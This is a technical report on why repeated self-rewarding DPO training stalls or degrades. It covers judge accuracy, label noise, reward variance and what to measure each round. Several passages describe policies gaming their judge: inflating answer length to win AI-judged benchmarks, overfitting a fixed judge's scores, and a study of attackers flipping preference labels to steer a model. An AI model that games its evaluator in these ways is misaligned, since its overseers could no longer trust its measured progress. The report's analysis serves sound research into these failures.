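# Why repeated self-training on preferences stalls or degrades when the reward signal weakens

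## The training loop and where its signal comes from

Repeated self-training on preferences trains a language model on its own answers to improve it. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks out a better and a worse one, and training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. The method is appealing mostly because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can do both the writing and the comparing. In published experiments, the first cycles usually help, sometimes a great deal. Later cycles tend to help less, and some leave the model worse than it was. Much of this decline, though not all, comes from the judge's comparisons, which are the loop's main source of information about which answers are good.

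Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses actions, which here are answers. The *judge* scores or ranks those answers. It can be a person, a separate *reward model* trained on human preferences to score answers, or the policy itself, prompted to grade them. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. A *round*, which many papers call an *iteration*, is one full pass of generating answers, judging them, building pairs and training.

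Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to train on preferences, has two stages. Engineers fit a reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the preference pairs can replace both stages. Later that year, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied this method, known as DPO, twice in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human pairs, had it write four answers to each instruction in a new set, used a fixed reward model to pick the best and worst answers, and trained again on the old and new pairs together. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. They called this procedure iterative DPO, and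 nearly every loop in this literature is a variant of it.

### One round, step by step

In January 2024 Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, dropped the outside reward model and let the policy grade its own answers. One of their rounds goes like this:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The policy samples four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the four differ.
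3. The same policy grades each answer out of 5. Its instructions award a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and ask for a short justification before the score. Grades vary from one attempt to the next, so the policy grades every answer three times and the average counts.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
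5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs.
6. The resulting model is the policy for the next round, and also the next round's judge.

Step 4 discards the two middle answers and all the scores. The training step receives only the remaining pair and which answer the judge scored higher, so it treats a pair graded 5 against 1 the same as one graded 4 against 3⅔.

### What DPO does with a pair

Preference training of this kind has a standard objective: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy. A constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward function $r$ the best policy under this objective has a known form,

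$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $Z(x)$ a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. They also assumed the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In a difference, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is an *implicit reward*, the amount by which the policy has raised or lowered an answer's log-probability since the reference model, times $\beta$:

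$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Its gradient shows what a single pair contributes:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big].$$

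In direct preference optimization (DPO), the update from each preference pair is the product of a weight and a direction. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these factors "adaptive weighting" and "directional guidance". The weight is a number between 0 and 1 that is large while the policy's implicit rewards disagree with the label and shrinks once they agree. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without it. The direction is the parameter change that makes the chosen answer likelier, minus the change that would make the rejected answer likelier. If the two answers are nearly the same, these changes nearly cancel and the update is small, however large the weight.

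For example, suppose $\beta=0.1$, the value that Yuan and colleagues used, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the weight is $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Some steps later, the chosen answer's log-probability under the policy has risen to −115 and the rejected one's has fallen to −125. The implicit rewards are now $0.1\times 5=0.5$ and $0.1\times(-15)=-1.5$, a margin of 2. The weight has dropped to $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12$ and the loss to about 0.13. The policy now gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and the pair has much less effect on further updates.

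Now suppose the judge ranked the pair the wrong way round. The weight still starts at 0.5, so the first step is just as large but goes in the wrong direction. If other pairs in the round have trained the policy to favour the truly better answer by a margin of 2, the mistaken label makes that margin −2, and the weight rises to $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, over seven times the weight of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2. This happens because DPO gives more weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong.

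In iterative DPO, the reference model is usually the previous round's policy. Wang and colleagues use this setup, as do Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, which treats each round as an operator that maps the current model to the next. Every round therefore starts with all implicit rewards at zero and all weights at 0.5. The drift penalty also resets, so it limits how far the policy moves within a round, but nothing in the loss limits how far the policy moves from the original model over several rounds.

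### The Self-Rewarding experiment

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and two small sets of seed data drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human-written and human-ranked answers. The first set contained 3,200 prompts with good answers, and the second was used to train the model to grade answers. Open Assistant has rankings but no written justifications, so the team had a fine-tuned model write justifications and scores, and kept only those whose scores matched the human ranking of the answers. They also removed some of the examples with a score of 4, which the model assigned too often. That left 1,630 grading examples for training and 541 for testing.

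Supervised training on both sets produced M1. One round of DPO on 3,964 preference pairs that M1 had written and graded produced M2, and a second round on 6,942 pairs from M2 produced M3. M1 was trained without preference pairs, so only two of the paper's three iterations are self-training.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | supervised, seed data | DPO, 3,964 pairs | DPO, 6,942 pairs |
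| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length, characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and in MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to multi-turn questions. GPT-4 also judged direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, where M2 beat M1 on 55.5% and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. In a small human evaluation with similar results, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and the later models beat a baseline without self-training by wider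 margins. The gains were smallest in mathematics and logical reasoning, which the team took as a sign that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

The judge accuracy row drew the most attention. Judge accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model put in the same order as people had, and is one of several accuracy measures that do not always move together. It rose even though the loop contained no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues guessed that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. If so, each round gives the next one better labels, which they called a "virtuous circle".

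Training on the human-ranked seed data raised the judge's accuracy by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, before the loop began. Two rounds of self-training then added only 3.0 points. Other measures of the judge had already stopped improving by M3. The share of prompts on which the model reproduced the full human ranking stayed at 14.3%, and among answers the model gave a perfect 5, the share that people had also ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

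Three side experiments show how much depended on the judge and on the contrast within pairs. In the first, the team left out the grading examples. The model then often failed to give a score in the right format, and the scores it did give bunched around 4, so only 541 prompts in one round and 429 in the next produced a usable pair. The resulting models still improved on the baseline but were far worse than M2 and M3. In the second, the team changed only the grading instructions. The supervised baseline's judge accuracy was 65.1% with the additive rubric and 26.6% with a multiple-choice rubric from earlier work. In the third, the team skipped preference pairs and fine-tuned on 11,254 answers to which the model had given full marks. The resulting model did no better than the baseline, with 29% of wins to the baseline's 30%. These results suggest that training on highly rated answers alone is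 not enough, and that the model learns a good deal from the worse answer in each pair.

Yuan and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as roughly maintained. The changes were small, but seven of the nine benchmarks they report in full fell from M1 to M2 and again from M2 to M3. They suggest that the Open Assistant prompts have little to do with the skills tested, and note that several of the tests score the probability of a fixed option rather than a written answer. Both points are reasonable. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether it was learning to exploit its own grading. They also note that they ran few iterations in a single setting and expect the improvement to saturate.

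### AlpacaEval and the problem of length

The length matters because it can raise the headline figure, the AlpacaEval win rate. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The tested model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each one, and GPT-4 Turbo then judges the two answers by giving the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model identical to GPT-4 Turbo would score 50%. The AlpacaEval leaderboard has carried a caution that its judges may favour longer outputs. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

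Their remedy is a regression. It predicts the judge's preference from three terms: one for the models, one for length and one for the difficulty of the instruction,

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big),$$

where $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ their answers to instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*, an estimate of how the model would fare if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Under this measure the same two requests moved GPT-4 Turbo only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The controlled ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where human users compare models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94.

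The figures from Yuan and colleagues predate this correction, and M3's answers were about a quarter longer than those of GPT-4 Turbo on the leaderboard, so part of the rise to 20.44% probably reflects length. In other loops, the raw and length-controlled win rates have differed widely. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, from June 2024, includes a run without a length penalty. By the third round, that run's length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below its raw win rate, and its answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's.

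Length does not explain everything, though. Two later teams repeated self-rewarding on smaller models and reported length-controlled results. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used self-rewarding as a baseline, with a rule that picks the shorter answer as the chosen one when scores are close, and answer length hardly changed. Wang and colleagues ran self-rewarding without such a rule.

| Length-controlled win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
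|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |

The levels cannot be compared across rows because the starting models and the GPT-4 versions that judged them differ. Within each row, the model ends well above where it began, so self-rewarding works, at least for a few rounds.

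### Where a signal can come from

A loop needs a way to judge which answer is better, and the published loops use four sources for this signal. One is an outside reward model, such as the one Xu and colleagues used, which adds information that the policy may lack. However, the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy's answers become less like the text the reward model was trained on.

When the policy grades its own answers, as in Self-Rewarding, the grading can get better or worse as the policy changes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* warns that if the judge does not improve, the policy can quickly saturate or start to overfit the judge's scores. Fu and colleagues analyse a simpler version without a written grade, in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy.

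Other loops use a built-in contrast between two sets of answers instead of scores. In SPIN, a method from early 2024, a person always wrote the chosen answer, and the previous round's model generated the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues point out that SPIN needs a human answer for every prompt and stops improving when the model writes as well as the people did, because the label then no longer marks a difference in quality.

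The remaining source of signal is agreement among samples. A *majority-vote reward* goes to any answer that matches the most common answer among the policy's attempts at the same question. It suits problems with one short final answer, such as a number, and is accurate exactly when the most common answer is correct.

### Stagnation, degradation and collapse

Papers use loose terms for the ways these loops fall short. In this report, *stagnation* means that further rounds bring little or no measured gain. The Llama 3 8B run above fits this definition, since it gained 4.49 points in its third round and 0.62 in its fourth. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that self-improvement without new information typically saturates after two or three rounds, whatever the model's capacity. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) finds that iterative DPO tends to level off after several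 rounds whether people or machines labelled the pairs. A single round with little gain is weak evidence of stagnation, because the next round may improve more. The Llama 3.1 8B run gained only 0.54 points in its third round and then 2.38 in its fourth.

*Degradation* means that further rounds make the model measurably worse than it was after an earlier round. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a drop in length-controlled win rate in the third round, both for its own method and for a baseline that uses a language model as judge. Wang and colleagues saw a steeper fall in a simpler loop that fine-tunes the policy on its own top-rated answers, without any rejected ones. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% to 9.58% by the second round, then fell to 6.63% by the fourth, below where it started. Whether a model has degraded depends on the measure used.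 M3, for example, had a higher win rate but a lower science score. An apparent drop may also be noise. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding run, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last round, but the margin of error was about 1.3 either way.

Here, *collapse* means severe degradation, such as accuracy near zero or the same answer to every prompt. A related literature uses *model collapse* for the decay of models trained repeatedly on generated text, and some authors use "collapse" for something much milder. Wang and colleagues write that self-rewarding training "collapses" when chosen and rejected answers become so similar that the DPO gradient vanishes. This is stagnation, because a vanishing gradient leaves the policy where it is. Their own self-rewarding run was still gaining on AlpacaEval in its fourth round.

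## Reward accuracy as a measure of the signal

When later rounds of self-training stop helping, researchers can check whether the judge still picks the better answer. They usually report this as reward accuracy, but they use the term for three different quantities, one of which can reach 100% even if every label is wrong.

### Three quantities with one name

Yuan and colleagues measured judge accuracy as agreement with human rankings on a fixed held-out set, which averaged 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. Because the set stays the same, a difference in accuracy between rounds reflects a difference in the judge. But the policy's own answers, which the judge has to grade in the loop, do change, so the fixed set may not represent them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.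 It ordered 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy it would be used to train.

Pair accuracy avoids this problem by using the round's own preference pairs. It is the share of pairs in which an independent evaluator also prefers the chosen answer. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu et al., 2024) measured it by having GPT-4 compare 100 pairs in each language, and called the result "reward accuracy". Pair accuracy depends on the answers as well as the judge, so it falls if the policy's answers become harder to tell apart, even when the judge is as good as before.

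The remaining quantity, *label fit*, is the share of pairs in which the trained policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one.

 

The reward accuracy that training software often logs measures how well the policy has learned the preference labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If a judge reversed every label in a round, DPO would still raise reward accuracy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that DPO is prone to overfit wrongly labelled pairs. Testing on held-out pairs rules out memorisation, but if the same judge labelled them, a high score may only mean that the policy has learned how that judge labels pairs.

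A policy with high label fit can still be more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. Suppose again that $\beta=0.1$ and that the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. Training moves them to −117 and −113. The implicit rewards are now 0.3 and −0.3, so the pair counts as correct, yet the policy is still about 55 times more likely to write the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while a model stayed close to its reference model, but they moved in opposite directions once the model was far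 from it.

### Why pair accuracy matters

Of these measures, pair accuracy has the most direct link to what training does. Take a pair with a truly better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and write $d=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ for the parameter change that favours the better answer. At the start of a round every DPO weight is 0.5. A correct label therefore pushes the parameters by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}d$, and a wrong label pushes them by exactly $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}d$. If a share $a$ of the labels is correct, and the errors fall at random, the expected push is

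$$a\cdot\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E[d]-(1-a)\cdot\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E[d]=(2a-1)\cdot\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E[d].$$

With 1,000 pairs and a reward accuracy of $a=0.8$, the 200 wrong labels cancel 200 of the 800 correct ones, leaving 60% of the expected update that perfect labels would give. At $a=0.6$, 20% is left. At $a=0.5$, the expected update is zero, but the policy still changes because the updates from a finite number of pairs don't cancel exactly. Below 0.5, training moves the policy towards worse answers.

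Wrong labels also limit how far a round can go. Once the policy favours the better answers by an implicit-reward margin of $m$, correct labels have weight $\sigma(-m)$ and wrong ones $\sigma(m)$. The expected push is then proportional to

$$a\,\sigma(-m)-(1-a)\,\sigma(m)=a-\sigma(m),$$

which reaches zero at $m=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. This applies to what the policy learns about similar pairs as a group. A large model can go further by memorising individual labels, including the wrong ones.

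More pairs can make up for random errors, at a price. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a version of DPO that corrects for a known rate $\varepsilon$ of random label flips. For a simplified class of policies with $d$ parameters, trained on $n$ pairs, they proved that the gap to the best policy is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

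Since $\varepsilon=1-a$, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ equals the earlier $2a-1$. Keeping the bound constant takes $1/(2a-1)^2$ times as many pairs as clean labels would.

| Pair accuracy | Share of the push left at the start | Margin at which the push stops | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | no limit | 1 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.41 | 25 |
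| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column comes from an upper bound, so it shows a growth trend but doesn't predict the outcome of a particular run. At $a=0.5$ there is no signal to recover, and the correction divides by zero. Most of this theory covers one round on a fixed dataset. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) bounds the error for a family of DPO-like losses but leaves open what happens when new feedback arrives during training.

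### Random and systematic errors

The factor $2a-1$ assumes that errors are independent of the answers' content. Real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, which add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of one round's pairs. A judge that errs at random on 20% of pairs and a judge that always picks the longer answer both have a pair accuracy of 0.8. Perfect labels would favour the longer answer in 80% of pairs and the shorter one in 20%, a net push towards length of 0.6. Random errors reduce this push to 0.36 and weaken the push towards every other feature too. Always picking the longer answer raises the push from 0.6 to 1.0, so the policy learns to write longer answers whether or not they are better, and collecting more pairs only reinforces this. If the longer answer is better in only 60% of the next round's pairs, the length-based judge's pair accuracy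 drops to 0.6, even though the judge has not changed.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found something similar with two real judges, both language models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%) and PPE-Preference (65.2% and 65.1%). The team used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

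The team suspected that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that did not match, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B only to choose correctly raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of correct choices with mismatched reasons to 46.9%. This explanation is less certain than the result that two judges with equal accuracy can train very different policies, because a judge's written reasons may not be what drives its choice, and Gemini 3 Pro produced both the reference reasons and the comparison.

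Errors can also do more damage on some pairs than on others. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who chooses which labels to flip in order to steer the policy towards a target. In the simplified policies it analyses, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the policy has learned, because the weights for the two possible labels, $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$, always add up to 1. The size of the shift depends on how much the two answers differ, so a few flips on the right pairs can matter more than many flips elsewhere. The paper's defence removes or downweights the pairs with the highest impact. A biased judge's errors are also spread unevenly, though not chosen to steer the policy, and a single accuracy figure does not show which pairs they affect.

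### How many pairs a measurement needs

An accuracy measured on $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The lowest per-language reward accuracy that Yang, Wu and colleagues reported was 0.57, on 100 pairs. The standard error is about 0.05, so the 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.67, which includes the 0.5 expected from a judge guessing at random.

With about 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 0.57 is barely distinguishable from 0.50. But if the true accuracy is 0.57, about half of such samples will give a lower figure, too close to 0.50 to show a difference. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 400 pairs. Comparing two rounds requires far more, because both measurements are uncertain and the changes are often small. Detecting a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 with the same reliability requires about 4,200 pairs in each round. Several pairs from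 one prompt also provide less information than the same number from different prompts, since their errors are likely to be related.

The evaluator makes mistakes too, and a larger sample does not remove them. If it is right with probability $e$, and its errors are independent of the judge's, the measured accuracy $\tilde a$ satisfies

$$2\tilde a-1=(2a-1)(2e-1).$$

With an evaluator that is right 80% of the time, a measured accuracy of 0.57 would correspond to a true accuracy of about 0.62. If the judge and the evaluator share a bias, such as one toward long answers, the measured accuracy can instead be too high.

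### Accurate judges that teach slowly

Even a perfectly measured accuracy leaves out how far apart a judge's scores are. Razin and colleagues studied this for policy-gradient training, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the size of the reward affects the update. They define the *reward variance* of a reward model $r$ for a prompt $x$ as the variance of its scores over the policy's answers, which equals half the average squared difference between two sampled answers:

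$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The gradient is then close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so this lower limit doubles when the variance is eight times smaller. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. Which of two reward models is better can also depend on the policy, they showed, because the same scores may separate one policy's answers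 but not another's.

The main experiment used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of the true reward. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels for different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but reduced the gaps between its scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
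|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself (the "true" reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models even beat ArmoRM. Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward, and they note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The average of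 variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall.

These results do not carry over directly to DPO, where moving the scores closer together without changing their order would not affect training. In practice, though, a judge whose scores are close together produces more ties, and small errors in its scores are more likely to reverse their order. Low variance therefore harms a DPO loop mainly by making the preference pairs fewer and less accurate.

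An earlier experiment suggested that the most accurate reward model does not necessarily produce the best policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from below 50% to about 70% for the others. The best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. They suggested that the most accurate ones led to overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed, since the reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable rewards for factuality.

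The evidence for the paradox is fairly weak. It comes from one dataset and one reward-model architecture, and the three models that scored the final policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models under test. The evidence is best read as a tentative reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone, and it doesn't justify preferring a less accurate one.

### Do benchmark scores predict training gains?

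Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, so the same doubts apply to them. The most extensive test is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four. The paper compares benchmark scores with results in two uses.

In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked from 16 samples. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models but could not separate decent ones from good ones, since reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality.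 Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy or had learned from different prompts, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then gave little or no improvement. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

Later studies also find weak links between accuracy and training results. Lai and colleagues report correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's benchmark accuracy and the results of training with it. A stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if the reasons also match, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. But the comparison covers a small group of judges, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between about 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for judging individual users' preferences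 and found rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, the highest for its own benchmark.

A DPO loop falls somewhere between the two uses that Malik and colleagues tested. Picking the best and worst of a few samples is much like best-of-N sampling, where accuracy predicts results well. But the loop then trains on those picks and repeats the process with the changed policy, and the predictions became unreliable under that kind of training. A benchmark score is therefore a reasonable way to rule out a bad judge before the first round, but what happens in later rounds still has to be measured directly.

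### What to record each round

Pair accuracy is more useful alongside a few easily computed measures that help explain why it has changed, such as the score gap between chosen and rejected answers. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested the effect of this gap by training image generators with DPO on the pairs with the largest gaps, the pairs with the smallest gaps, or all pairs. Training on the largest gaps was fastest and gave the best final results, while training on the smallest gaps gave the worst.

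A gap between grades can also come entirely from noise. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the judge's grades vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest and lowest grades will differ by about 0.6 points on average, while pair accuracy is no better than chance. Grading the selected pair again and recording the new gap removes this effect, because the new grades were not used to select the pair.

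The tie rate is the share of prompts whose best and worst answers get the same score. These prompts yield no preference pair, so a rising tie rate means less training data. Discarding them may also make the model overconfident about ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that models trained only on clear preferences gave near-certain preferences on tied pairs from a translation test, while models also trained on ties stayed much closer to 50–50.

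The number of usable pairs, after removing ties and grades in the wrong format, can only be interpreted alongside the number of prompts and the pair accuracy. If pair accuracy had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 as the Self-Rewarding loop went from 3,964 pairs to 6,942, then under the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, the first set would be equivalent to about 1,430 clean pairs and the second to only about 280.

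Measuring the diversity of answers to the same prompt, for example by their average similarity, helps to locate the problem. If the score gap shrinks while the answers stay as varied as before, the judge has probably become worse at telling them apart. If the answers have become more alike, the judge may be working as well as before but comparing answers that differ less. Measuring how often one round's judge agrees with the next is another easy check.

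None of these measures shows whether the policy is improving. Measuring that requires scoring its responses to fixed prompts with an evaluator outside the loop, preferably one unrelated to the judge, so that the two are less likely to share biases. The training loss is not a substitute, because *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that one model can have a lower DPO loss than another but a worse win rate. Even for the Self-Rewarding loop, Yuan and colleagues used an outside evaluator, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training, comparing checkpoints saved every 200 steps on 253 validation prompts. Because such an evaluator influences which checkpoint is kept, the final comparison needs different prompts and ideally a different evaluator.

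## How much a model can gain from its own judgement

A model that grades its own answers receives no new information except the prompts. The usual explanation for why training on those grades can still help is that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. For example, a model that solves a problem in four attempts out of ten may be able to pick out most of the four correct answers, and training on its picks makes correct answers more common. The possible gain depends on how much better the answers are after the model filters them.

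### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* defines this quantity formally. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that a model $f$ writes. A judge $g$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution,

$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

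and the *generation-verification gap* is the resulting gain in quality:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If $w$ is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise, the reweighting is a filter, and the gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all answers. The gap can be measured without training, so the value of the judgements can be separated from the effects of the update. A round improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever the update loses in copying the filtered answers.

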